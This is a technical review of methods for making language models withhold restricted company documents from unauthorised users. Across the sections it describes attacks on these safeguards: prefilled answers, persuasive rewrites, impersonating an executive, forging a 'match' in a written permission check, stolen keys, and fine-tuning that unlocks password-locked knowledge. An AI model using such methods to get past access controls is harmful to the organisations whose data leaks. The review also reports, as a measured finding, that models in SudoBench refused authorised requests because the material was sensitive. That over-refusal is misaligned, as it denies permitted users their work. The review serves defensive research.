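Here f is the model in training, f₀ is a copy from before this training, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Suppose x is a question about D2 without the key, and β is 0.1. The two models are identical at first, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves the probability of the salary figure, the loss falls to 0.626. Training leaves the salary in the weights, because the same weights have to produce it when the key is present.

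Liu and colleagues tested the method on medical questions and on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. TOFU is closer to a company's private documents, since a model can't have learned the answers elsewhere. They fine-tuned each model on all 200 authors and then restricted access to information about 20 of those authors. With the key, Llama-2-7B's answers overlapped with the correct ones almost as much as before the restriction (0.933 against 0.947, where 1 is complete overlap).

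Liu and colleagues' main table lists only "Refusal" for restricted questions asked without the key, but their precision and recall figures imply that the models answered some of them. The TOFU test had 4,000 questions that the model should answer and 400 that it should refuse. Llama-2-7B answered 97.43% of the 4,000, or about 3,897. These made up 98.26% of all its answers, so it must have answered about 3,966 questions in total. The other 69 or so were restricted questions asked without the key, which is 17% of the 400. The same calculation gives 11% for Llama-3-8B and 1% for Llama-2-13B. On the medical questions, the rate was below 1% for all three models.

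Liu and colleagues also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and every model refused every restricted question. This is hard to reconcile with the 17% unless a string of unfamiliar tokens itself makes refusal more likely. Anyone is unlikely to guess the key, since Llama-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁵ possible keys. A leaked key is a more realistic danger, because all authorised users share one key and the company would have to retrain the model to change it. Because there are only two levels of access, the key would give Charlie the office closure plan as well as the salary bands.

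### Disguised questions and job titles

*sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes only two kinds of user, an expert and a layperson, but it replaces the key with a signal that users can't copy. A small language model rewords every question before the main model receives it. The software leaves common words alone and randomly divides the rest of the vocabulary into one half for experts and one for laypeople. For an expert's question, the software subtracts 10 from the small model's score for every token in the laypeople's half, which divides that token's odds against an unpenalised one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The reworded question might then contain "essential" for an expert and "necessary" for a layperson. A layperson who copies an expert's wording gains nothing, because the software rewords the question again.

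The main model learns to answer the expert's version of medical and legal questions and to refuse the layperson's. With this rewording, GPT-4o refused the layperson every time on medical exam questions unlike those in training, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini refused 64% of the time. After similar fine-tuning on the original wording, GPT-4o refused only 1% of the time.

Saha and colleagues then attacked the models by supplying the first words of a real answer and asking for the rest. The attack succeeded in about 0.5% of attempts against GPT-4o and 23% to 44% against GPT-4.1-mini. When they gave GPT-4o the expert's wording, it succeeded 93% of the time, so the model was using the hidden signal. They present their method as a supplement to existing safeguards. The restricted material was general medicine and law, so the tests don't show how well the method would protect a specific fact, such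 as one person's salary.

Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, trained models on two invented organisations with 20 roles each. In one, a chief executive supervised the other 19 people directly, while the other had four department managers in between. Software put the user's role before each question, and the model had to learn from examples which roles could ask what. For each question, the training data included examples for the lowest role with access, that role's manager, a role without access and an outsider.

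The six models that wrote full answers let through between 24% and 34% of unauthorised requests on questions adapted from a public dataset, and between 30% and 50% on questions written for the invented organisations. Models that only decided whether to grant access did somewhat better, but the best of them still let through 18% on the first set and 25% on the second.

On the adapted dataset, Llama-3.1-8B rejected 99.7% of requests from roles that didn't exist in the organisation, but only 74% from real roles without permission. Bob has a real role, so the 74% figure applies to him. Almheiri and colleagues grouped the questions by similarity and assigned each cluster to a role. This can produce arbitrary boundaries, which may have made the task harder, but a company's permissions can be just as arbitrary.

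Another test added phrases to requests, such as a false claim to be the chief executive. A model trained to grant or deny access rejected 70% of these requests, and 87% after training on similar tricks. Almheiri and colleagues don't address how to add or change roles after fine-tuning. Their models learn the access policy itself from examples, so a new policy seems to need new training.

### Writing out the check: Chain-of-Authorization

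Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, put the user's current permissions in the prompt and train the model to write out a permission check before it answers. Each permission has a label. Let C(u) be the user's labels, and let C(q), C(e) and C(g) be the labels needed for the question, for any retrieved passages and for any software tools the model would use. The model should answer only if:

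C(q) ∪ C(e) ∪ C(g) ⊆ C(u)

Suppose the example company uses the labels "handbook", "pay" and "closure", and Bob asks what a senior engineer earns.

1. Before the model runs, the company's software looks up Bob's permissions and puts "handbook" in the system prompt. Bob can't edit this part.
2. In the resource review, the model writes that the question is about "pay".
3. In the identity check, it writes that the user's permission is "handbook".
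4. It compares the two and writes its decision, "mismatch".
5. It writes a refusal that begins with "Sorry".

For Charlie, the system prompt would contain "handbook" and "pay". The model should then write "match" and give the salary band.

The software can label users, passages and tools because they are known in advance, but Bob's question isn't. In training, the correct label for each question comes from the dataset, but afterwards the model has to supply it. Li and colleagues' notation is ambiguous here, since one formula seems to put the question's label in the system prompt, but their templates have the model write it.

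The check therefore depends on the model predicting the right label. Suppose Bob asks for help with a job advertisement for a senior engineer. If the model labels this request "handbook", the remaining steps correctly lead to "match", and the model may fill in the salary band it learned from D2. The check compares labels and doesn't trace which documents the facts in an answer came from.

Li and colleagues create three kinds of training example by changing the user's labels:

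| Kind of example | User's labels | Written decision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Exactly those the question needs | Match | The correct answer |
| Mismatched | Some labels, but not all those needed | Mismatch | A refusal |
| Public | Only a special "public" label | No permission | A refusal |

For an input X, written steps T and a response Y, the loss is:

L = −Σ log π(T, Y | X), where π(T, Y | X) = π(T | X) · π(Y | X, T)

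This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, applied to the steps and the response as one text. The second factor depends on T because the model writes its response after the steps and can use them. Li and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA adapters and gave every permission label its own new token. The matched examples contain the restricted answers, so a single adapter learns both the facts and when to withhold them.

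### Rejection rates and attacks

Li and colleagues tested three models on five datasets: two with questions to answer from the weights, two with labelled passages, and one on operating a mobile phone. They report that the models rejected nearly 100% of requests, both from users with no permission and from users with the wrong one, and that accuracy for authorised users usually stayed near that of ordinary fine-tuning.

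They give exact figures for the weapons-related questions in WMDP, which are labelled biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. They also tried eight kinds of attack. Two added instructions about how the model should begin or style its response. Five used GPT-4o to rewrite each question persuasively, for example by appealing to an expert. In the eighth, a model repeatedly revised the question based on how well earlier versions had worked. The table shows the share of unauthorised questions that Chain-of-Authorization failed to refuse.

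| Model | Wrong permission, no attack | Wrong permission, worst attack | No permission, no attack | No permission, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.14% | 0.27% | 6.54% | 9.12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14% | 0.27% | 0% | 0.27% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.27% | 0% | 0% |

A rate of 0.14% is one of the 732 test questions. These rates are far lower than those of Almheiri and colleagues' models, but three broad subjects are much easier to tell apart than the responsibilities of 20 roles. The 6.54% rate is odd because a user with no permissions should be the simplest case. Li and colleagues don't explain it, but it affected only the smallest model.

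The attacks were weak. Under six of the eight, Qwen3-1.7B was less likely to answer a user with no permission than when the user asked a plain question. None was specific to Chain-of-Authorization, though an attacker who knew its format could disguise a pay question as a handbook question or include a forged check that ended in "match". Li and colleagues also counted any response containing "Sorry" as a refusal and any other response as a successful attack, so they measured whether the model refused rather than how much restricted information it revealed.

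Li and colleagues' comparison with SudoLM is weak evidence of how well SudoLM works when properly trained. Without any attack, their version of SudoLM failed to refuse between 79% and 100% of questions from users with the wrong permission. But Liu and colleagues designed SudoLM for two levels of access, not for several labels. The version in this test also answered authorised WMDP questions with little better than chance accuracy on two of the three models, so something probably went wrong in its training. Li and colleagues trained it at a learning rate of 0.000005, and found in a separate experiment that even 0.00001 was too low for their own method. The learning rate may not be the cause, though, because DPO often uses low rates.

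### Whether the written steps cause the decision

A model could learn to write a convincing check and then ignore it. To test this, Li and colleagues took questions that Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly for authorised users and, in separate trials, introduced a contradiction by changing either the user's permission in the system prompt, the resource review, the identity check or the final decision. Each change raised the refusal rate from 0% to 100%. For example, when they forced the decision to read "mismatch", the model refused even though the system prompt contained a valid permission.

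This is good evidence that the written steps can cause a refusal. Li and colleagues don't report the opposite test, in which the user has no permission but the steps contain a false "match". If the steps also control the decision in that case, the model would release the answer. A model that refused anyway would be safer, but its refusal would depend on something other than the written check.

Li and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after the check. Activity for authorised and unauthorised questions overlapped at the end of the prompt but formed separate clusters once the model had written its steps. They interpret the separation as a sign of authorisation reasoning. But by then the text contained the word "match" or "mismatch", so some separation was almost inevitable.

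*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) provides better support for writing the steps out. The researchers asked models to turn questions into database queries, but only if the user's role allowed access to the necessary tables and columns. They scored refusals by F1, which is high only if the model refuses most unauthorised questions and few authorised ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.74 when it didn't.

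### Why shared weights are a problem

The main objection to all these systems is that the model answers Bob using weights that contain the salary bands. The model must be able to give Charlie the salary bands, so only its trained behaviour stops it from giving them to Bob.

A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so training can make "match" very unlikely after Bob's question but can't rule it out. Even if each unauthorised question had only an independent 0.14% chance of getting an answer, a user who asked 500 of them would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one. Real failures aren't independent, so the model might never reveal some secrets but might reveal others every time someone asks in a certain way.

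If someone copies the weights, the damage is also greater than with separate adapters, where a thief who stole only the handbook adapter would learn nothing about pay. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, object that systems such as SudoLM put the credential in the prompt, so anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model to behave as if the credential were there. They cite experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in which training on a small number of examples restored abilities that a password was supposed to lock. An administrator or a thief with the weights could do this.

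### Whether one model is easier to scale and change

Li and colleagues reply that separate models become impractical as permissions get more complex, and that a check inside the model can adapt to each situation. *Locket* (2025) makes the same objection to training a different model for every combination of locked features. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds that restricted knowledge is too entangled with general ability to separate cleanly. The number of combinations matters less for systems like AdapterSwap, which need only one adapter per group.

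Chain-of-Authorization handles more labels than Jayaraman and colleagues' adapters could combine. One of its datasets, MMLU, has exam questions in 57 subjects, each subject with its own label, and the model answered the questions from its weights. Another dataset has 1,234 labels, but it is limited evidence of scale because it has only 1,252 training examples, about one per label. Its labels were also attached to passages in the prompt, so the model could copy a passage's label and compare it with the user's. Ordinary software can make that comparison without errors, and filtered retrieval does so before the model sees the passage.

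The matched training examples also give the user exactly the labels that the question needs, but users commonly hold more. Alice holds three labels and usually needs one, and a manager with access to 60 groups might hold 59 that are irrelevant to a question. A model could do well in training by checking that the user's labels are identical to the required ones, when it should check that they include the required ones. It would then refuse most of the manager's legitimate questions. Li and colleagues don't report a test with extra labels.

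How flexible the system is depends on what changes:

| Change | Chain-of-Authorization | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie leaves payroll | Remove "pay" from his prompt | Stop loading the pay adapter for him |
| Charlie may still read D2 but not D3 | Remove "pay" from his prompt, then retrain the shared model with a new label | Bar him from the pay adapter, then train a new one on D2 |
| The company deletes D3 | Retrain the shared model without D3 | Train a new pay adapter on D2 |
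| The company creates a new permission group | Add a label and train the shared model further | Train one new adapter |

Moving people between groups is equally easy in both designs, but changing documents is harder with a shared model, because it learned which questions belong to which label and stored every group's facts in the same weights. SudoLM is even less flexible because, according to *Locket*, password systems like it need further fine-tuning for each new client and each new feature.

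Putting the whole policy in the prompt would avoid retraining when the policy changes, and Klisura and colleagues tested this too. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to read a list of permitted tables and columns. It scored 0.933 on databases from the same collection as its training data, but 0.663 on a different collection with longer policies. On that second collection, it refused 81% of the unauthorised questions, but 44% of its refusals were mistakes. Its score there fell from 0.77 with short policies to 0.55 with long ones. Mistral-7B without fine-tuning scored 0.816 when it checked finished queries in a separate step, so what the fine-tuned model had learned didn't carry over well. Sun and colleagues likewise argue that alignment training handles hierarchies of roles poorly.

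Without special training, even leading models often misapply permissions. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them in April and May 2026 for *SudoBench*, using pairs of office tasks in which the same request was authorised in one version and unauthorised in the other. When given a list of the user's permissions and a note of who had written each document, the models handled both versions correctly in 49% of pairs. They refused 86% of unauthorised requests but completed only 63% of authorised ones. GPT-5.4 and three others refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests while completing no more than 61% of authorised ones. A common mistake was to refuse because the material was sensitive, even though the user had permission.

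Siu and colleagues tested actions such as sending a file, not knowledge in weights, and the models had no training for the task. They conclude that permission checks belong in the surrounding software. A company could partly follow this advice with Chain-of-Authorization. The model would write only the label for Bob's question and then stop, and ordinary software would check that his permissions include that label before letting the model continue. The software would never misread Bob's permissions, and a prompt could not make it report a false "match". But the model could still choose the wrong label, and even with the right one, it would answer using weights that contain every group's documents.

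## Switching access with keys and internal activations: LOCKET, Permit and anchored control

Chain-of-Authorization uses weights that contain every group's documents, even when it answers Bob. LOCKET keeps the original restricted text in a separate adapter, which it uses only when a prompt begins with a secret key. Some other systems use a key to rearrange a single set of weights, while others leave the weights unchanged and alter the numbers the model computes as it answers.

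### A key that selects an adapter

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents LOCKET. (*Locket*, by a different team, merges adapters into a model to make it refuse questions about locked features.) Unlike a system with one adapter per permission group, LOCKET can train several adapters on different versions of the same documents. A revealing adapter trains on the original text, and a masking adapter trains on a copy in which software has replaced names, dates and other personal details with a marker. A third kind trains on the documents under differential privacy.

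Suppose Charlie sends a question with his key.

1. The key is a string of 20 letters and digits at the start of the prompt. The company's private tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, turns the whole key into a single token.
2. The base model processes the prompt with every adapter switched off.
3. A small neural network called the gate reads the base model's internal vector for the key token and gives each adapter a probability. The software loads the most probable one.
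4. The software removes the key, and the model answers the rest of the prompt with that adapter.

If the key is missing or wrong, the gate should choose the masking or privacy adapter, which Shaaban and Elmahallawy call "defended".

Text after the key can't change which adapter the gate selects. The model processes tokens from left to right, so its vector for the key depends only on the key and a fixed start marker. Shaaban and Elmahallawy confirmed this with 3,922 prompts, including jailbreaks, keys with one character missing, and real keys placed later in the prompt. They also tried each of the model's 128,259 tokens in first position. The gate selected the intended adapter every time, and only the key activated the revealing one.

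### What leaks with and without the key

Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested LOCKET on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR), Yelp reviews and Enron emails. In a ranking attack, the attacker takes a passage with a name missing and finds which of several candidate names the model assigns the highest probability. The ECHR and Yelp tests used 50 candidates, so random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. In an extraction attack, the attacker generates text and looks for personal details from the training documents. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B with a masking adapter. The figure before each slash is the result with the key, and the figure after it is the result without the key.

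| Dataset | Names guessed correctly | Personal details extracted | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | 29.4% / 11.8% | 6.8% / 0.2% | 5.89 / 11.01 |
| Yelp | 22.0% / 3.6% | 2.9% / 0.3% | not tabulated |
| Enron | 40.6% / 11.3% | not reported | not tabulated |

Generating more texts helped an attacker without the key only slightly. On ECHR, going from 500 to 15,000 texts increased the number of personal details recovered from 3 to 46 with the key, but only from 0 to 3 without it. Masking worked less well for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, which still revealed 2.1% of the personal details in the Yelp reviews when the attacker lacked the key, compared with 4.8% with it.

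Guessing 11.8% of names is well above chance, but some of the correct guesses may come from clues in the text, as with the film reviews used to test DOMBA. Another of Shaaban and Elmahallawy's experiments provides a control. They trained a revealing adapter on each of three datasets, each with its own key, and one masking adapter on all three together. On ECHR names, the ECHR adapter scored 29.4% and the masking adapter 11.7%. The Yelp and Enron adapters, which were not trained on the court cases, scored 7.7% and 10.4%. On the other two datasets, the masking adapter also scored about as well as adapters trained on unrelated text. Masking therefore seems to hide names from this attack almost as well as leaving the documents out of training. The samples are small, though, with only 60 to 80 names behind each figure in a related test.

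Masking does less to hide which documents were in the training data. Shaaban and Elmahallawy ran a membership test on 5,000 court records from the training data and 5,000 others. The area under the curve was 0.69 with the key, 0.63 with the masking adapter and 0.50, the same as guessing, with the privacy adapter.

Company permissions often protect more than personal details. If software masked the place and date in D4, the text would still reveal that an office will close. Bob would be using weights trained on a document he may not read, which breaks the all-documents rule. To follow the rule, the company would have to train his default adapter on the handbook alone. LOCKET would then amount to one adapter per permission group, plus a key.

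*SecureGate* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026), by the same researchers, tests a related design for several organisations that train a model together without pooling their documents. Without the key, Llama-3.2-1B predicted ECHR text less accurately, and its average perplexity rose from 6.32 to 15.89. The same adapters scored 6.46 and 16.03 without a gate, so the gap comes from the adapters, not the gate.

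### Stolen keys and authorised insiders

LOCKET's threat model is an attacker who can send unlimited prompts and already knows something about the people in the documents. The attacker can't realistically guess the key, which has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values. Someone who steals a valid key gets the revealing adapter until the company replaces the key. The company does this by creating a vector for the new key and adjusting the gate, without retraining the adapters or the base model. This improves on SudoLM, which has to retrain the model to change its key.

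Shaaban and Elmahallawy exclude authorised insiders from their threat model, because the system can't distinguish an insider's misuse from legitimate use. They also assume that the attacker can't read the adapter files. This assumption is essential, since anyone who copied the revealing adapter could load it onto the public base model without a key.

A key shared by a whole group also makes it awkward to remove one person. If Charlie knows the payroll key and leaves payroll, the company has to replace the key and give the new one to everyone still in payroll. With ordinary logins, an administrator can remove Charlie from the group without affecting anyone else.

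### What a learned gate adds to a software check

Shaaban and Elmahallawy say that a company can check roles in ordinary software before a request reaches the model, and that LOCKET complements this by choosing the privacy policy during generation. But their routing results suggest that the gate is unnecessary. Its input depends only on the first token, so there are only 128,259 possible inputs. A lookup table with one entry per key could make the same choices by loading the adapter that matches the first token. The private tokenizer has already recognised the key before the gate runs.

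The gate also has drawbacks that a lookup table doesn't. Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained it on 24,030 artificial examples, and they repeat the test of every possible first token before releasing a new gate. The gate adds less than 4% to the total time for an answer but accounts for 42% to 50% of the wait for the first token.

As with SudoLM, the company's server could insert the key for Charlie. But the server would first have to decide whether Charlie may use the adapter, and it could then load the adapter directly instead of inserting a key.

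Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, builds access control deeper into the model but also relies on ordinary software. His system has separate keys for general, coding and mathematics requests, and scrambles the model's last internal vector if the key is missing. He recommends having a trusted service handle the keys, and in normal use the software blocks any request that lacks a key before the model generates anything. With Llama-3.2-3B, a key for the wrong role still unlocked a useful answer for 3% to 8% of prompts. The scrambling code slowed generation by about 40%.

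### Two arrangements of the same weights

A software check is no use if the company publishes the model's weights, since users can run the model without the company's software. El Feghali and colleagues designed Tiered Language Models for this case. Everyone gets the same file of weights. The key is a list of swaps between neurons, such as a certain neuron in layer 3 with one in layer 7, and between attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens. The swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values. The original arrangement is the public model, and the rearranged one is the private model.

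Swapping parts of an ordinary trained model ruins it, so the developer has to pretrain both arrangements together:

1. In pretraining, both arrangements learn from public text. The weights that the key moves learn only from the private arrangement's errors, while all the others learn from both. The public model therefore learns to depend less on the movable weights.
2. In fine-tuning, the private arrangement learns the restricted documents. Only the movable weights change, and a penalty discourages changes that alter the public model's predictions.

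The quantity that fine-tuning pushes down is:

L = L(private) + β · KL(public before, public now)

L(private) is the private arrangement's loss on restricted text. KL measures how far the public model's predictions have moved from those it made before fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

For their main test of restricted facts, El Feghali and colleagues invented 400 people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary, and trained a model with 180 million weights on these people's biographies. The model recalled all 400 people's details with the key and none without it.

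They then attacked the public model by fine-tuning it on half of the biographies. After 100 passes, it still recalled nothing about the other 200 people, the same as a model that had never learned any biographies. Part of the key was almost useless until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps.

These results are better than those of password-locked models, although the fine-tuning attack by Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked general abilities rather than isolated facts, such as invented salaries, where one person's gives no clue to another's. El Feghali and colleagues also counted a fact as recalled only if the model's most probable answer was exactly right, so a membership test might find traces that theirs missed. They acknowledge that fine-tuning leaves a statistical signature on the movable weights, and offer no mathematical proof of security.

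For a model with 100 billion weights, the key would take up about 266 kilobytes, compared with 1.9 gigabytes for a LoRA adapter of similar usefulness. Pretraining can take as little as 5% more compute than usual if the private arrangement is trained only at every twentieth step.

El Feghali and colleagues also trained a model with three private levels, each including everything below it. The example company would fit this pattern, with the handbook in the public model, pay at the next level and the closure plan above that. The pattern would not suit a company where payroll and sales each have their own secrets, because neither group's access includes the other's.

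Access is also hard to revoke. If Charlie has downloaded the weights and holds a key, nobody can take the pay information back. Even on the company's own servers, switching to a completely new key would mean pretraining the model again, because it learned to work with the old swaps from the start.

### Changing what the model computes

The remaining methods change neither the weights nor the choice of adapter. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector for every token, called its activation. In Llama-3.1-8B this is a list of 4,096 numbers, which the next layer uses as its input. Researchers have found that some properties of an answer, such as whether it is a refusal, correspond to directions in this space of vectors. Adding a vector *v* that points in such a direction can change what the model writes:

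h′ = h + v

Here *h* is the original activation and *h′* is the altered one. To enforce permissions this way, a developer has to find directions in activation space that correspond to what each user is allowed to know.

### Steering towards an anchor

In activation-space anchored access control, Zhang and colleagues represent each permission by an average activation, which they call an anchor. They run sample questions for each of five departments (personnel, finance, legal, sales, and research and development), record the activation at the last token of each question, and average these activations by department. They use only a few middle layers, where activations for different permissions are easiest to tell apart. The method needs labelled examples but no training of the language model.

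When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the activation is from the anchor for that user's permission. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the system refuses. In between, the software adds:

v = α(c_u − h) − β Σ (c_j − h), summed over the permissions *j* the user lacks

Here c_u is the user's anchor and c_j is the anchor for a permission the user lacks. The first part pulls the activation towards the user's anchor, and the second pushes it away from the restricted anchors. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02. If one number in the vector is 3 for the question, 1 for the user's anchor and 4 for a single restricted anchor, then v for that number is 0.6 × (1 − 3) − 0.02 × (4 − 3) = −1.22, and the number falls from 3 to 1.78.

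Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on a set of 11,000 artificial company questions. They compared anchored control with a general prompt that didn't mention permissions and with a prompt that listed the access rules. The ranges below cover all three models.

| Method | Restricted terms in answers | Successful impersonation attacks |
|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 2.5% to 4.7% | 89% to 92% |
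| Access rules in the prompt | 1.8% to 3.3% | 28% to 31% |
| Anchored control | 0.5% to 0.9% | 8% to 10% |

Anchored control took 10% to 25% longer than the general prompt. It gave permitted answers about as well as the prompt with access rules on two models, but on Gemma its score fell from 0.81 to 0.75.

The drop in successful attacks is large, but it's unclear how much of it comes from steering. When Zhang and colleagues varied the settings in another test, the rate of restricted terms was 1.3% both with the pull towards the user's anchor switched off and at the strength they chose. Refusals may account for much of the drop. The experiment also provides little evidence about protecting secrets in weights, since the models kept their original weights and had never learned the artificial company's answers.

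Some company permissions would be hard to represent with anchors. The formula has one anchor for the user, and Zhang and colleagues say the method may fail when permissions overlap or when a question combines information from several departments. They also tested only single questions, so they don't know whether Bob could collect a secret in pieces over a long conversation.

### Permit: learning the directions

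Sun and colleagues look for directions shared by all permissions. They give a model the same question and document twice, once with a system prompt that states the user's permission and once without it. The difference between the two activations is the shift that the permission causes. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the 4,096 directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these shifts, and 76 accounted for 90%.

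This suggested that a few directions would be enough to control permissions. Permit learns 32 of them, along with a separate adjustment for each permission, from examples of answers that each permission allows. The base model stays fixed. During generation, the software does the following at one layer:

1. It multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix R, which reduces it to 32 numbers, z = Rh.
2. It adjusts these numbers for the user's permission *k*, giving z′ = W_k z + b_k.
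3. It converts the difference back to full size and adds it to the activation:

h′ = h + αRᵀ(z′ − z)

They set α to 0.5. In another version, called gated, the second step multiplies each of the 32 numbers by a value between 0 and 1, so it can only shrink them.

Sun and colleagues tested Permit on questions about hospital records with four levels of access. For one patient, the lowest level produced only a general statement, the next gave her age, sex and symptoms, the third added her name, and the highest included her address and telephone number. They compared Permit with a prompt containing no access rules, a prompt containing the rules, and ControlNet, an earlier method that also steers activations. The table gives the share of answers containing a forbidden detail, followed by an F1 score for how accurately and completely the answers gave the permitted details.

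| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: leakage / F1 | Qwen2.5-7B: leakage / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No access rules | 96.8% / 0.85 | 97.0% / 0.77 |
| Access rules in the prompt | 9.0% / 0.83 | 42.2% / 0.54 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% / 0.62 | 17.7% / 0.62 |
| Permit | 0.0% / 0.83 | 2.5% / 0.80 |
| Permit, gated version | 0.1% / 0.82 | 11.0% / 0.71 |

Unlike ControlNet, Permit stopped most leaks without making the permitted answers worse. When attackers told Llama to treat them as administrators, Permit leaked in 1.0% of cases, compared with 14.0% for access rules in the prompt and 7.8% for ControlNet. Permit hardly slowed the model.

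The leakage test looks for matching text, so it can miss a paraphrase. A more important limitation is that the restricted details were in the prompt, not the weights. The records had labelled fields for the name, telephone number and address, so ordinary software could have deleted the forbidden fields before the records reached the model. Sun and colleagues didn't compare Permit with this simpler method. They rightly argue that filtering can't control what a model infers from the remaining text, but the leakage test checks for the forbidden details themselves.

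### Retraining, roles and reachable knowledge

The methods differ most in what a company must do when permissions change and in what the model can still use when Bob asks a question.

| Method | Access levels tested together | Work needed for a new permission | Restricted material during Bob's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCKET | Three datasets with separate keys, plus a default | Train an adapter and adjust the gate | Original text learned only by an inactive adapter; the default adapter may have learned a masked copy |
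| Tiered Language Models | Three nested private levels, plus a public one | Pretrain with another key, unless the model has a spare level | In the active weights, but in the wrong arrangement |
| Anchored control | Five departments | Calculate an anchor from labelled examples | Anything in the prompt or weights stays there |
| Permit | Four levels | Train an adjustment, and possibly new shared directions | Anything in the prompt or weights stays there |

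Permit should need the least storage when there are many permissions. Its 32 shared directions take 131,072 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, and each permission adds only 1,056. A company with 500 permissions would need about 660,000 numbers, far fewer than in a single LoRA adapter of the usual size. But 32 directions might not be enough to separate 500 permissions, and nobody has tested close to that many. A training run took about two hours on one GPU.

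Neither activation method needs retraining when Charlie changes jobs, because ordinary software supplies his current permission. That software could also remove restricted passages from his prompt, as filtered retrieval does. Sun and colleagues present Permit as a supplement to existing access controls. Permit would be most useful when a single paragraph mixes permitted and restricted facts without labelled fields, so that software can't easily remove the restricted facts without losing the permitted ones.

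## What each design guarantees and where restricted content still leaks

Permit and anchored control reduced leakage in tests, but neither comes with a proof that Bob can't get a salary figure. Some other designs have one, although it may no longer apply if he copies the model's files. The comparison depends on who is trying to get the information. An ordinary user asks normal questions and may come across restricted content by accident. A determined user sends any number of prompts, in any wording, but sees only the answers. Someone with the weights has copied every weight file, but not the document store or any secret key.

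In the table, "proved" means an argument covers every possible question if the assumption in the last column holds. "Bounded" means a proof limits the leak without ruling it out, and "tested" means only that experiments found limited leakage.

| Design | Guarantee | Enforced by | Ordinary user | Determined user | Someone with the weights | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered retrieval | Only permitted passages enter the prompt | Search software | Proved | Proved | Proved | ACLs are correct and the index is current |
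| One model per group of readers | The model learned only from documents that all its users may read | Software that selects files and users | Proved | Proved | None | ACLs are correct, and access to the model follows later changes |
| Separate adapters or FlexOlmo experts | Only permitted weights compute the answer | Software that loads the weights | Proved | Proved | None | ACLs are correct, and restricted text doesn't affect the choice of weights |
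| DOMBA | A limit on each token's exposure | The formula that combines two models | Bounded | Bounded | None | No secret is in both partitions |
| GRAM | None | Training labels and module switches | Tested, by prediction loss | Tested, by prediction loss | None | The core learned little from restricted text |
| SudoLM, Chain-of-Authorization | None | The model's trained behaviour | Tested | Tested, with weak attacks | None | The model recognises every restricted question |
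| LOCKET | Only the key activates the revealing adapter | A learned gate | Tested | Tested | None | The key is secret, and masking removes everything restricted |
| Tiered Language Models | None | A secret arrangement of the weights | Tested | Tested | Tested | The key is secret |
| Anchored control, Permit | None | Software that alters activations | Tested, on text in prompts | Tested, and some attacks succeed | None | Known directions capture the restricted facts |

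Filtered retrieval is the only design with a proof of protection against all three, because the weights contain nothing restricted. Jayaraman and colleagues extend their definition of a relevant answer to filtered retrieval by replacing permitted weights with permitted passages. The table leaves out an outsider who hijacks Alice's assistant, because that attacker acts with her permissions.

### The argument for deterministic control

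Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft and Jayaraman and colleagues, most of whom work at Oracle, both conclude that a company should accept only the designs with a proof. Their combined argument has five premises:

1. A model can reveal any document it was trained on, in ordinary use as well as under attack.
2. An ACL is an absolute rule. Bob may not read D2 at all, so a system that usually withholds it doesn't enforce the rule.
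3. Cleaning the training data, filtering the output or changing the training procedure makes a leak less likely but can't exclude one.
4. An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.
5. Ordinary software can exclude the leak, by checking permissions before the model uses a document or the weights trained on it.

The extraction experiments support the first premise. For the third, Bhatt and colleagues consider the alternatives. Scrubbing tools look for personal details such as names, so they would miss a pay policy. Training methods that discourage memorisation would have to be so aggressive that Charlie would lose the benefit too. Scrubbing is unreliable even for names. Segal and colleagues cite attacks that reconstructed removed names from the surrounding text with high accuracy.

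The argument still applies to a company that tolerates some risk and so might reject the second premise. Jayaraman and colleagues write that "access control is absolute" as a definition of success, not a finding. Companies accept small risks with paper files, and one might accept a one-in-a-million chance of revealing its salary bands. But it would need to know that the chance is that low, and experiments give a rate only for the attacks that researchers tried. The next attacker may find a wording that works every time.

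"Deterministic" is a slightly misleading word for what these researchers want, because repeatable output doesn't give a company a guarantee that covers every input. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports an experiment in which models chose a software tool for each of 200 tasks. With every tool visible, they chose a forbidden one in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks, depending on the model. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) gives the range as 4.0% to 37.0% when the prompt listed the permitted tools. When software removed the forbidden tools from the list, the rate was zero. The models ran with randomness switched off, so they were deterministic in the everyday sense, but they still chose forbidden tools in the first two cases.

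The fifth premise is true, but relying on it can make the model worse, because the documents that all of its users may read can be too few to be worth training on. DOMBA allows a small, bounded leak in exchange for a better model.

### Probabilistic protection as an extra layer

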